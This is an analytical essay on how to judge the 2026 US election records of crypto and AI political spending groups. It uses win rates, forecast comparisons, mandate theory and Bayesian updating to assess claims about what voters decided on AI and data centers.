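White counts one fewer race and two fewer wins than Fairshake. The extra race can account for only one of those wins, so White and Fairshake must also have scored at least one race differently. The difference could, for example, involve races that had not yet been called or a candidate who won a primary but left the race before November, both of which appear in White's breakdown of spending by all crypto super PACs. One scorer might count such a candidate as a success and another as a failure. The discrepancy barely changes the win rate, which is 91% or 92%.

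The mix of races matters far more. A group with no influence that backed 74 candidates with a 97% chance of winning each and 18 with a 50% chance would expect to win about 81 of 92 races, or 88%. Fairshake's 91% is only slightly higher.

According to White, about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost. The network lost three of its four competitive general elections, including the Ohio Senate race. If the 18 competitive races include those four, it won nine of the other 14, which were presumably primaries. The difference fits the experimental evidence that campaigns persuade more voters when there is no party label on the ballot, but it could also be due to chance or the Democratic landslide.

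Crypto groups also had some expensive failures in primaries. In Illinois they spent $10.3 million opposing Juliana Stratton in the Democratic Senate primary and $2.5 million opposing La Shawn Ford in a House primary, but both candidates won. White wrote that it was unclear at the time whether voters were reacting against the money or whether the groups had opposed strong candidates.

A larger tally shows the same gap between success rates by race and by dollar. According to White's online tracker, *Election results*, crypto and AI spending succeeded in primaries for 80 of 88 seats, failed in four and had mixed results in four. That is a 91% success rate by seat, but only 72% of the money went to the winning side.

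### What 10 out of 18 can show

The informative part of Fairshake's record is its 10 wins in 18 competitive races, but 18 races are too few to show much about its influence. If every race had been a coin toss, a group with no influence would have backed at least 10 winners about 41% of the time.

Statisticians express this as a range of true rates, where the true rate is the share a group would win over a very long run of similar races. With a true rate of 31%, a group would win 10 or more of 18 races only about once in 40 tries. With a true rate of 78%, it would win 10 or fewer about as rarely. By the usual 95% standard, Fairshake's record is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 31% to 78%, so the network could be either bad or very good at winning close races.

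Even this range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the races as independent. In a landslide, many close races go the same way for the same reason. The true win rate also wouldn't measure the effect of Fairshake's spending. If its candidates would have won 60% of their races without help, a true rate of 60% would mean the spending didn't raise their win rate.

### The AI groups in the early primaries

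The AI networks' record began on 3 March, when Texas and North Carolina held their primaries. All three candidates backed by Leading the Future won, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The network had spent $500,000 on Jessica Steinmann and $750,000 on Chris Gober, who won Republican primaries in Texas, and $500,000 on Laurie Buckhout, who won one in North Carolina.

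The network had also backed Jace Yarbrough and Tom Sell in Texas. Fox News reported that the network's four Texas candidates, on whom it had spent $1.4 million, "all won or advanced to the runoff". Reaching a runoff isn't a win, so a full count after the first round would have been three wins and two undecided races. Steinmann and Gober account for $1.25 million of the Texas money, leaving about $150,000 for Yarbrough and Sell.

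The wins should be compared with how often similar candidates win without the group's support. Steinmann had Trump's endorsement, a large advantage in a Republican primary. Buckhout had been her party's nominee in the same district in 2024, so many primary voters already knew her name. Leading the Future may have helped both, but a forecaster would have given them good chances without considering its advertisements.

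In Illinois the network backed two former members of Congress, Melissa Bean and Jesse Jackson Jr. It spent more than $1 million on Bean, who won the Democratic nomination. Fox News listed Bean among the network's victories and didn't mention Jackson. A reader who sees only the winners' names can't calculate the network's success rate.

Public First had a more mixed start. It had put $1.6 million behind Valerie Foushee, a Democratic House member from North Carolina, who led by little more than 1,000 votes and faced a recount when Axios wrote. Two Texas Republicans it backed, Alex Mealer and Carlos De La Cruz, went to runoffs, as did Colin Allred, a former Democratic congressman challenging the incumbent, Julie Johnson.

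Of these races, Foushee's is the most likely to have been changed by AI money. The $1.6 million comes to $1,600 for each vote of her 1,000-vote lead, so it could have decided the race even if it was only an eighth as effective as television advertising in past Senate races. This doesn't prove that it did, because incumbents usually have other advantages and her opponent's supporters were also campaigning. We also can't tell whether any voters it swayed had AI in mind.

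Axios described Leading the Future's three winners as running in Republican seats that all but guaranteed them places in Congress, but Buckhout lost in November. Public First's two Texans, De La Cruz and Mealer, won their party's nominations and then lost as well. Buckhout therefore counted as a success for Leading the Future in March and a failure in November, while the two Texans went from undecided to successes to failures. A group that can choose when to stop counting can usually pick a date that makes its record look good.

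### The AI groups in November

Applying White's split to Leading the Future leaves few races to analyse. The group backed candidates in many safe seats, and they won. Gage counts three candidates it backed in competitive general elections, Darline Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Buckhout, and all three lost. Gage lists one win outside the safe seats, by Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat in Florida's 25th District. If that seat counts as competitive, the group's record in competitive races is one win in four.

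The Democrats that Public First backed won, and the Republicans it backed mostly lost. The table combines the general election results that Gage names and excludes Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Across both networks, all five Democrats won, but only one of the eight Republicans did, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. A candidate's party therefore predicts these results far better than which AI network backed the candidate. In Florida's 25th, the networks took opposite sides, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. He lost to Moskowitz, a Democrat, in a landslide year for Democrats, so the result is weak evidence of a defeat for AI safety, though a supporter of light regulation could present it as one.

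Public First's success rate in this group, five of nine, is higher than Leading the Future's one of four. But four of Public First's nine candidates were Democrats, including Scott Wiener in San Francisco. If each network had backed the same number of candidates from each party, in equally difficult seats, the gap might well have disappeared.

The two smaller groups had perfect records. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that Tomorrow Together won all six races it spent in, but cautioned that it was unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional results. All five of Guardrails Alliance's general election targets lost, for a combined record of 11 for 11. Both groups had targeted Jon Husted, so the 11 successes involve ten candidates. Nine of those were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from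 that of the Democratic wave.

The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in California. A national swing towards Democrats can't explain his defeat, so it is more interesting than another Republican loss. But it is still only one race, and the cause could have been local.

Few of these records are long enough to distinguish a powerful group from an unlucky one:

| Record | Result | True rates compatible with it |
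|---|---|---|
| Fairshake, competitive races | 10 of 18 | 31% to 78% |
| Leading the Future, competitive general elections | 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |
| Public First, general elections named by Gage | 5 of 9 | 21% to 86% |
| Tomorrow Together | 6 of 6 | 54% to 100% |
| Guardrails Alliance, general elections | 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |

A true rate of 60% falls inside all of these ranges, so luck and the choice of which party to oppose can explain almost all of the difference between losing every competitive race and winning every race. The groups may still have differed in effectiveness, and the races weren't equally hard.

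### Comparing each result with an earlier forecast

The better comparison is with a forecast made before the group spent anything. For every candidate the group backed, an analyst takes the probability of winning given by a forecaster with no stake in the race. Adding these probabilities gives the number of wins to expect without the group's help:

surplus = actual wins − sum of the forecast probabilities

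Suppose a group backs 20 candidates, 15 with a 95% chance of winning and five with a 40% chance. The expected number of wins is 14.25 + 2, or 16.25. If 17 win, the group can truthfully announce an 85% success rate, but 17 is less than one win above the expected number, and chance alone often moves the total by one or two.

Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the crypto exchange Coinbase, mostly endorsed candidates in 2024 who were already likely to win. Of 39 endorsed candidates, 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning and another five had at least 75%, according to White's figures. Even at those minimums, about 28 of these 32 candidates would be expected to win if the endorsement had no effect. Of all 39, 32 were incumbents.

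The forecast has to predate the group's spending. If a group spends $2 million on an unknown candidate in April and a forecaster calls that candidate the favourite in October, the forecast may already reflect the spending. White's tracker counts general elections rated "toss-up" or "lean" as competitive and those rated "likely" or "solid" as uncompetitive. If any of Fairshake's 74 favourites became favourites because of its spending, this split understates the effect of that spending.

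An old forecast can't account for later events that have nothing to do with the group. When Leading the Future announced its support for Flint, Fox News described his Montana district as reliably Republican, and Trump had endorsed him. His defeat was far worse than that forecast, but plenty of Republicans without AI money also lost seats that had seemed safe in the spring. The group's surplus should therefore be compared with that of similar candidates it didn't support. If Republicans in comparable districts won two fewer races than forecast out of every ten, a group whose ten Republicans also won two fewer than forecast did no worse than average.

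Primaries seldom have good public forecasts, but an analyst can still write down the obvious predictors before the group starts spending, such as incumbency, earlier office, endorsements and any independent polls. Those predictors would have made Lasher the favourite in Manhattan and Flynn an outsider in Oregon. The analyst also needs to record from the start every candidate the group supports, including those it later stops mentioning, and to score primaries and general elections separately.

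A positive surplus would still not prove that the group's spending worked. A group with good private polling can pick candidates whom public forecasters underrate, and it would then beat the forecasts without changing any votes.

Wins and losses are also a crude measure. It would take about 200 races to reliably distinguish a group that wins 60% of its toss-ups from one that wins half, and White's tracker lists 16 competitive general elections in 2026 for all the crypto and AI groups combined. Margins are more informative. A candidate who loses by four points when forecasters expected a 12-point loss has done well, but a win rate counts the race only as a loss. Bores may be another example, since he finished far above his early polls. But few voters knew who he was when those polls were taken, so his rise should be compared with how far other little-known state legislators usually rise.

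## How election results are turned into mandates

Campaign groups publicise their win rates because a good record seems to reveal something about voters. White recalls that after the 2024 election, the crypto network Fairshake cited its 91% win rate as proof that "the voters last year were clear". Its advertisements had hardly mentioned cryptocurrency, so most of those voters had no chance to express a clear view on it. Political scientists have long argued about whether anyone can justifiably treat an election result as an instruction, and have studied what happens when politicians believe that it is one.

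### What a mandate claim assumes

On election night in 1980 the incoming vice president, George H. W. Bush, said that Ronald Reagan's victory was a mandate for change, peace, prosperity, compassionate leadership and hope, among other things. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, noted in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency* (1988) that only 50.9% of voters had voted for Reagan. He later published the argument as an article, "Myth of the Presidential Mandate" (1990), which became the standard case for scepticism about such mandates.

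Dahl relied on Stanley Kelley's *Interpreting Elections* (1983), which sets out what a believer in mandates has to assume:

- Voters' message about a policy is plain to everyone and specific enough to follow.
- The winner must treat that message as a command.
- Voters hold stable views on the policy, and clearly more than half of them agree.
- Except in emergencies, a government shouldn't make major changes until voters have had a chance to consider them in an election.

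The first assumption is already a problem for claims about AI. Mills reported that Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser on the *Newsweek* panel, said the voters he had heard from weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control. Legislators can sympathise with that feeling, but it isn't specific enough to turn into a bill.

Dahl thought most mandate claims go wrong by inferring why a candidate won from the fact that they won. An election shows which candidate got the most votes. Someone who claims a mandate also assumes that people voted for the winner because of the winner's policies, which can be false even after a landslide.

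Kelley checked this with surveys of the 1964 and 1972 elections, which Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon won easily. Some of their main policies had large majorities among the voters who cared about them. But no more than 21% of respondents mentioned any one of those policies as a reason to like the candidate or his party. Kelley concluded that neither president's claim to a mandate was well supported.

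The 23% of voters in 2026 who called AI and data centers a crucial factor can't be compared directly with Kelley's slightly lower results, because those voters were rating an issue that a pollster had named, while Kelley's respondents had to think of the policy themselves. In 2004, 27% of voters cited "moral values" when the pollster named it, but only 14% did when they had to come up with their own answer. By Kelley's standard, the case for a mandate on AI policy in 2026 is probably much weaker than the case for policies he had already judged too weak to support one.

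Kelley thought mandates were possible. In his view, surveys could show why people voted as they did, so an analyst could in principle establish that most of them had chosen the winner for a particular policy. Dahl accepted this but replied that the analysis is difficult and arrives long after politicians have announced what the election meant. For example, *The American Voter*, a study based mainly on interviews from the 1952 and 1956 elections, came out in 1960.

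Polling is much faster now. Curi (2026), in *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, could draw on early results the morning after the vote, while officials were still counting votes on some data center measures. But good evidence about voters' reasons still takes longer, because analysts need final results, and often repeated interviews with the same people, to compare districts and voters properly.

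According to Dahl, winning an election gives a president the authority and opportunity to try to pass a policy, but it gives the same to every member of Congress who won on the opposite platform. He thought none of them has a special right to say what the voters meant.

### What a margin can reveal

Kelley and Dahl were looking for voters' reasons. Other researchers have argued that politicians can learn something useful from the size of a victory, even without knowing the reasons behind it.

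Suppose two parties disagree about how much the government should do, and neither is sure what the typical voter wants. If the party that wants it to do more wins by one point, both parties will conclude that the typical voter is about halfway between them. If it wins by 14 points, both will conclude that the typical voter is closer to the winner. The losing party then has a reason to move towards the winner, and the winner has a reason to go further than it had planned.

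Ronny Razin (2003) built a formal model of elections in which winners respond to the margin in this way. Voters in such an election have two reasons to vote, to help choose the winner and to influence the winner's policies. Because each vote slightly changes the margin, even a Democratic voter in a safe Republican seat can influence policy a little. But the two reasons can conflict. Someone who wants the Democrat to win but govern cautiously might vote Republican in a race the Democrat can't lose. If many people voted like that, the margin would be harder to interpret.

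In *Mandates, Parties, and Voters* (2007), James Fowler and Oleg Smirnov found evidence that parties do respond to margins, with both parties tending to shift in the winner's direction after a big win. (This is not the Fowler who studied party loyalty and shark attacks.)

Arguments that an election gave a mandate work best when the parties disagree about one thing. The Democrats' 14-point lead in 2026 gave Republicans good reason to change something, but prices, the war in Iran, the president and data centers all contributed to it. A party can't tell from a national margin how much of it was about AI.

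### What a campaign promise can justify

Kelley's last condition supports a more modest mandate. A candidate who campaigns openly on a policy and wins has given voters a chance to object. The winner can then claim that voters consented to the policy, though not necessarily that they demanded it.

A good example from Dahl's own history is the presidential election of 1832. President Andrew Jackson had vetoed a bill to renew the national bank's charter that year. The candidates disagreed about the bank, voters knew it, and no other issue was as prominent. Jackson won, and even some of his opponents admitted in private that his victory was something like popular approval of his policy.

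Gina Hinojosa's win in Texas meets some of these conditions. Curi reported that she campaigned on a moratorium on data center construction that would last until the state passes a law on the centers' effects on water, electricity, air and property rights. If she imposes one, Texans can't fairly complain that she hid the plan. But the result would not show that most Texans voted for her because of it. A Republican who won elsewhere after promising to welcome data centers has just as much consent from voters.

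Few people could claim even a weak mandate for the laws that the two big AI political networks were fighting over, because the networks' advertisements mostly left AI out. A member of Congress who won with their help is entitled to vote for or against federal preemption of state AI laws, but can't say that voters endorsed that position.

In *Presidential Mandates* (2001), Patricia Conley treats mandates as part of a contest between the president and Congress. She uses elections since 1828 and case studies from Truman to Clinton to predict which presidents will ask for major policy changes at the start of a term. A president gains from claiming a mandate if members of Congress believe voters would side with the president in a fight, and loses face if Congress calls the bluff. On this theory, a mandate claim is partly a forecast of whom voters would support, so a president who expects to lose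 the fight has a reason not to claim a mandate.

### How one explanation comes to prevail

Within days of Barack Obama's win in 2008, news outlets had published 204 stories containing the words "Obama", "election" and "mandate", according to The Monkey Cage's *Does Obama Have a "Mandate"?* (2008). Most elections attract several competing explanations at first, but people usually remember only one or two later.

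Marjorie Hershey traced this process in a 1992 study of press explanations for Reagan's re-election in 1984. Journalists and politicians first offered a wide range of explanations, and coverage then narrowed to a few. Reagan's popularity didn't necessarily mean that the country had moved right or that voters wanted more conservative policies. *Comparing Competing Theories on the Causes of Mandate Perceptions* (Grossback, Peterson and Stimson, 2005) reports that Democratic candidates for the House won 52% of the vote on the same day, and that public opinion had moved to the left during Reagan's first term.

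Presidents promote their own explanations of election results. Julia Azari studied presidential communications from Herbert Hoover's time onwards for *Delivering the People's Message* (2014), and Lawyers, Guns & Money's *how mandates can matter* (2015) uses her data to describe presidents' growing use of mandate rhetoric. Azari argues that presidents often talk this way when they are on the defensive. In 1973, as the Watergate scandal threatened his presidency, Nixon told the country that its votes the previous November had been a mandate to finish what he had started.

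The losing side's explanation can matter just as much, because it shapes what the party does next. Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 election by fewer than 80,000 votes across three states, so almost anything that lost her a few votes could have been decisive. For *Learning from Loss* (2020), Seth Masket interviewed Democratic activists about why she lost. Some blamed Clinton or her campaign, some blamed Russian interference or the FBI, and others thought the party had talked too much about race and gender. Masket argues that this last explanation, and the worry about which candidates the country would accept, helped Joe Biden win the 2020 nomination as the safe choice. The explanation could have this effect without being proven, because enough Democrats were afraid of losing the same way again.

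The explanation that data centers decided the 2026 election had several advantages over rival explanations. Within two days of the vote, journalists had a simple number to report, 40 wins in 41 local contests. Winning candidates repeated the explanation on stage. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects examples from victory speeches, including Sherrod Brown's "I do not work for data centers." The usual midterm swing against an unpopular president probably accounts for more of the result, but that explanation is familiar and gives nobody credit for the wins.

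### When members of Congress believe in a mandate

Politicians have to respond to an election before researchers can work out what it meant. In *Congressional Response to Mandate Elections*, Peterson, Grossback and colleagues (2003) doubted that elections carry the messages people find in them, but predicted that many members of Congress would act as if they did.

*Mandate Politics* (Grossback, Peterson and Stimson, 2006) identifies only three elections after the Second World War that the press agreed were mandates: Johnson's landslide in 1964, Reagan's first victory in 1980, and the Republican takeover of Congress in 1994, which was a midterm like 2026.

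To measure the response, Grossback and his co-authors looked for members who voted unusually at the start of a new Congress. They used ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group, to identify votes that divided liberals from conservatives. They calculated each member's share of liberal votes for the whole year, along with a running share from January that they checked after every ten votes. They counted a member as responding to the election if the running share was well away from the yearly share, in the direction of the winning side. A Democrat who voted with liberals 80% of the time in 1981, but only 60% of the time that spring, might be counted.

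Using every Congress since 1960, the three researchers estimated what makes more members respond:

| Difference between two elections | Change in the number of members responding |
|---|---|
| A chamber of Congress changes hands | +19 |
| The winning party gains about 45 more seats | +36 |
| The presidency changes party | +40 |
| The president wins with less than half of the vote | −45 |

Changes in party control produced larger responses from members of Congress, but a president's popularity alone did not. When the same party kept the White House, a bigger presidential victory went with a smaller response. Grossback and colleagues attribute this to what members already knew. Nixon's 1972 landslide, for example, was expected, so it gave members no reason to think they had misjudged their voters. This counts against Conley's theory that members give way because they fear a popular president.

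*Electoral Mandates in American Politics* (2007), by the same three political scientists, describes the effect as bursts of unusual activity that last some months and then stop. But laws passed during a burst, such as the 1965 law that created Medicare and Reagan's large tax cut of 1981, stay in force after it ends. The political scientists count some of these laws among the most important changes in American policy.

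The estimates rest on only about 20 elections, so they are rough. The order of bills may also distort them, because a new majority chooses which bills come up first and may start with popular ones that the other side finds hard to oppose. Members would then seem to shift early in the year and shift back later, even if the election had not changed how they would vote on any particular bill.

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and took both chambers. If the pattern held in 2027, about 55 more members could respond than after an uneventful election, or roughly a tenth of Congress. That figure comes from adding the first two rows of the table and is only a rough guide to scale, because the effects don't simply add up in the model.

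The shift in voting would probably be smaller on AI, because the measure covers liberal and conservative voting in general. A Republican worried by the 2026 election might move left on health care without changing position on AI, and opinion on AI regulation doesn't divide neatly along party lines.

The losing party may also no longer think it has to cooperate. Lawyers, Guns & Money contrasts two Republican Senate leaders. After the 1964 landslide, Everett Dirksen thought that working with Johnson was both his duty and good politics. Mitch McConnell later reasoned that most voters don't follow procedure or know whom to blame for gridlock, so blocking the other side's agenda does a party little harm. If Republicans follow McConnell's reasoning in 2027, they could believe that voters dislike data centers and still refuse to give Democrats the votes they need to reach 60 in the Senate.

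### Why winners and losers tell different stories

John Kingdon interviewed candidates in Wisconsin after the 1964 elections and published the results in 1967. Winners tended to think voters were well informed and had chosen on the issues and the candidates' qualities. Losers tended to think voters knew little and had followed party labels or circumstances beyond a candidate's control. Kingdon called this the congratulation–rationalization effect. Because only winners take office, a legislature is full of people inclined to believe they were elected on the issues.

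The 2026 victory speeches fit this pattern. Leading the Future responded that 2028 would show who actually cares, which resembles a loser's explanation. But Alex Bores, who had lost his primary in June, told Curi after the general election that AI had made its "official debut" as the biggest issue in American politics. Bores wrote New York's AI safety law, so he still had a stake in the issue after he lost.

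People can also choose an explanation to fit a result they have already seen. Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam modelled this in *Using Models to Persuade* (2021). In their theory, everybody sees the same facts, and persuaders then offer competing explanations. Listeners accept the explanation under which the facts were most likely, and use it to update their beliefs.

Darline Graham's defeat in South Carolina can illustrate this. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that voters punish candidates for having AI money behind them. All the numbers in the table are invented.

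| Explanation | Chance Graham loses if voters punish AI money | Chance she loses if they don't | Overall chance of the result | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None offered | 60% | 50% | 53% | 34% |
| "The AI money doomed her" | 100% | 40% | 58% | 52% |
| "A weak candidate in a terrible year" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |

The overall chance in the second row is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 40%, or 58%. Of those 58 percentage points, 30 come from cases where voters do punish AI money, so the listener's new belief is 30/58, or 52%. Without any explanation, the same defeat would have raised the listener's belief only from 30% to 34%. The persuader has changed the listener's mind without adding any facts, by describing the race so that the known result seems to follow.

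The third explanation fits even better, because it makes the defeat certain either way. A listener who accepts it goes back to 30% and has learned nothing. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that when persuaders compete, explanations that make the result look inevitable tend to win, which leaves people believing what they believed before. So a listener who hears from both AI networks won't necessarily learn more about voters than one who hears from a single network. If both networks had stated before the election how likely Graham was to lose, they would have had less freedom to fit a story to the result.

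### Competing readings of 2026

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026) on 5 November. In it, Kleinman wrote that Americans in both Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI, and that voters wanted "strong and effective guardrails now". Brad Carson, a co-founder of both Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public First, told Curi that voters had sent a clear message that they wanted rules for AI and data centers. Alan Butler, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), saw the election as a "resounding victory", according to a news report quoted in EPIC's *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026).

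In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, Jennifer Huddleston and Christopher Gardner (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, separated AI's role in the campaign from its role in voters' decisions and ballot measures, and both from the consequences for policy. In the press, Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, described a "resounding defeat" for data center construction "at all levels of government".

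| Reading | What it infers | What evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public First: a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation | Candidates lost because of their side in the AI dispute | Similar candidates of the same party, on different sides of the dispute |
| Kleinman: voters want guardrails now | Winners' positions on AI are what voters chose them for | Results for candidates who ran on regulation and lost, as well as those who won |
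| Butler: a resounding victory | Heavy technology money on the losing side shows public distrust | Results for Republicans without that money |
| Fairshake: about 92% success | Its support helps candidates win | Forecasts made before it spent |
| Leading the Future: 2028 will show who cares | 2026 was not a real test | A statement now of which 2028 results would prove it wrong |
| Sam Altman: AI money in politics is clearly not working | Spending doesn't achieve its aims | Votes, and laws, compared with what would have happened without it |
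| Mansoor: defeat at all levels | Local votes and candidates' wins have the same cause | Evidence that the issue changed votes for candidates |

Mansoor's reading is best supported for the local measures, in which people voted directly on data centers. It is much weaker for governors and members of Congress, who would have benefited from the Democratic landslide whatever they had said about data centers.

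The same landslide complicates Kleinman's claim. Bores ran on regulating AI and lost to a rival who also supported it, so that primary provides little evidence either way. The general election results of Republicans backed by Public First, a pro-regulation network, are harder to reconcile with the claim, because four of the five lost. Voters may not have known these candidates' views on AI, but that would also be true of many of the Democrats who won.

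Fairshake's figure doesn't support any claim about cryptocurrency voters, because most of its candidates were favourites. White's opposite reading also goes beyond the evidence. White wrote that November had brought a clearer answer on whether crypto's primary defeats in Illinois were a backlash against the industry's money. But Fairshake's three defeats in competitive general elections were all Republican losses in a Democratic landslide, so they are weak evidence of a backlash.

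Two organisers at the campaign group Make the Road Action made the most detailed causal claim. In the In These Times opinion article *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, they wrote that the Pennsylvania Republicans Ryan Mackenzie and Rob Bresnahan had lost "in part due to" their support for AI and data centers. Each had won his seat by less than two points in 2024, so with a national swing of about 16 points, both would probably have lost without the issue. The organisers had also found that more than 77% of the voters they surveyed in the area were worried about data centers, which is evidence of those voters' preferences but not of why they voted as they did.

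The same article reported that six of the eight incumbents who had received the most money from executives at Palantir, a data company, lost their races, but donors often give the most to incumbents at risk of losing. Susan Collins of Maine, the top recipient, was a Republican senator in a state that usually votes Democratic for president.

### The evidence closest to AI regulation

Curi reported that Democratic groups ran advertisements in House races in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania attacking Republican incumbents for a 2025 vote that would have weakened state AI laws, and that challengers there won. Curi called this a winning strategy. These advertisements are more relevant to Public First's dispute with Leading the Future than anything about data centers, because they concern whether states may regulate AI.

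But the study of the 2010 health care vote would be hard to repeat here. The relevant vote was probably on the tax and spending bill that House Republicans passed in May 2025, which included a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Nearly all of them voted for it, so there are few Republican "no" votes for comparison. The bill also covered taxes and health care, so voters may have disliked the vote for reasons unrelated to AI. A more promising test would compare districts where the advertisements ran with similar districts where Democrats attacked the Republican over something else.

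One result on the same night favored the technology industry. California's Proposition 40, a 5% tax on the wealth of billionaires, appeared to be heading for defeat when Curi wrote. Wealthy technology figures had funded the opposition, but Governor Gavin Newsom and other leading Democrats also opposed the tax. Neither this result nor the losses of candidates backed by technology money is good evidence of whether voters are in revolt against the industry, because voters had plenty of other things to consider in both cases.

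### Statements that go against the speaker's side

Most of these people drew the conclusion that suited their cause, so their statements reveal little beyond what they already wanted. Altman's remark deserves more attention because it goes against his interest. OpenAI's president was among Leading the Future's largest donors.

After the Manhattan primary, Dean Ball suggested that the attack on Bores had backfired and that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, according to a report on the website of Encode, an advocacy group. OpenAI was about to hire Ball as head of strategic futures. Micah Lasher, who won the primary, wanted a moratorium on data centers, which Bores did not.

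Neither remark proves that the spending failed. OpenAI had begun to support stronger safety rules in the states, so its executives had another reason to distance the company from a group known for fighting such rules. Altman spoke in October, before the general election, so he can't have been interpreting its result.

A group's silence after an election is even harder to interpret. Leading the Future spent millions to defeat Bores but did not celebrate when he lost in June. Axios reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the loss. The group could equally have believed that its advertisements worked but seen nothing to celebrate in Lasher's victory.

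### What politicians have done since

The new Congress and the new governors take office in January 2027, so by early December most of the response was speeches and promises. Mansoor reported that the incoming governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all promised moratoriums on new data centers. Curi was more cautious about Ohio and Georgia, where the winners favoured restrictions but it was not yet clear what form these would take.

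Some winning candidates have made promises that their new office gives them no power to keep. James Talarico, elected to the US Senate from Texas, had called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. The research group Good Jobs First puts the projected cost of the exemption at close to $3.3 billion, as Ruddock reported in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). But the Texas legislature decides whether to end it, and a US senator has no vote there.

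Hinojosa's promise could have large effects because Texas accounts for 41% of the new data center capacity planned in the United States for 2028, according to figures Curi cited from the research firm SemiAnalysis. A pause of more than six months would cause long delays there, whether or not the issue won her any votes. Ohio, Georgia and Arizona also elected Democrats, and pauses in all four states could delay nearly two-thirds of the capacity planned for 2028, though most political analysts didn't expect Democrats to block construction permanently.

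Votes in Congress in early 2027 will help test whether members believe that voters demanded action on AI. If they do, some Republicans who narrowly won re-election should support AI bills that they would have opposed in 2026. If they return to their old positions by the autumn, that would look like the brief shifts that followed the 1964, 1980 and 1994 elections. Researchers should count bills on data centers separately from bills on safety reporting and preemption, because a member could respond to voters on data centers alone.

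## How analysts, laboratories and advocates should update

AI companies, campaign groups and legislators will make decisions in early 2027, before researchers have worked out why people voted as they did. They can still learn from the election results, each of which should make a particular claim somewhat more or less credible. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the size of the change.

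### How far one defeat should move a belief

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A belief held with 50% confidence has odds of 1 to 1, and one held with 75% confidence has odds of 3 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 10 raises a 50% belief to 91%, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

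Before the Manhattan primary, an analyst might have thought there was a 50% chance that Alex Bores's stance on AI would win him votes. Bores was an underdog, so he would probably lose whether or not it did. If the analyst put the probability of a loss at 0.60 with a helpful stance and 0.68 with one that had no effect, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.68, or about 0.88. A loss would then lower the analyst's odds from 1 to 0.88, and the probability from 50% to about 47%.

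Those probabilities are invented, but a forecast from before the vote suggests they are about the right size. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, a post that a supporter published on the forum LessWrong two months before the primary, gave him a 30% chance of winning, as did prediction markets. The invented numbers imply 36%. A win would have had a ratio of 0.40/0.32, or 1.25, and raised the belief from 50% to 56%. That is a bigger change than the loss caused, because a win would have been more surprising.

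The forecaster expected politicians to draw a very different lesson from a one-point win for Bores than from a one-point loss, and thought they would be wrong to. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose an analyst expected Bores to lose by 2.5 points if his stance helped and by 4.7 points if it didn't, with a typical error of 10 points either way. (These expectations produce the 0.60 and 0.68 probabilities of losing.) A one-point loss would raise the analyst's belief that the stance helped from 50% to 51%, and a one-point win would raise it to 52%. The actual loss, by about four points, would leave it at almost exactly 50%, whereas knowing only that Bores lost would lower it to 47%.

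The same defeat is also weak evidence that Leading the Future's attacks hurt Bores. The forecaster had given him a 20% chance of winning in October 2025, before the group made him its main target. If the attacks raised his chance of losing from 80% to 85%, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and a 50% belief that they hurt him should rise by less than two percentage points after his defeat. The post predicted that the group could take credit for his likely defeat whether or not it had caused it.

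### Why 41 local votes count as far fewer

The local votes justify a much larger update, but on the narrower claim that in most places where a company proposes a data center, most residents oppose it. If the restrictive side would win 90% of local votes when this claim is true and 45% when it is false, each win has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the first win raises the claim's probability from 50% to 67%.

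Multiplying the ratios for all 41 contests in Ballotpedia's count, 40 wins and one loss, gives odds of about 200 billion to one. One evening of local elections can't justify that much confidence. The multiplication is valid only if the contests are independent, meaning that once you know whether the claim is true, the result in one town doesn't help you predict the result in another.

These contests were not independent. Wilmington's voters decided four of the measures that Lundry lists, and the other three results were predictable from the first. Ohio held 21 of the votes, during a Senate campaign about data centers, and all seven moratoriums were in Maine. A jump in power bills or a bad week of publicity could have affected many of these towns at once.

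Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent observations that a set of related ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of observations and r is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 41 contests and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 41/9, or about 4.6. The formula was made for averages, so it is only a rough guide here. Nobody has measured the correlation, and the effective number would be about 14 if it were 0.05 and about two if it were 0.5.

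Counting them as five wins gives a likelihood ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32, which raises a 50% belief to 97%. That 47-point update is still much larger than the three-point update from Bores's defeat.

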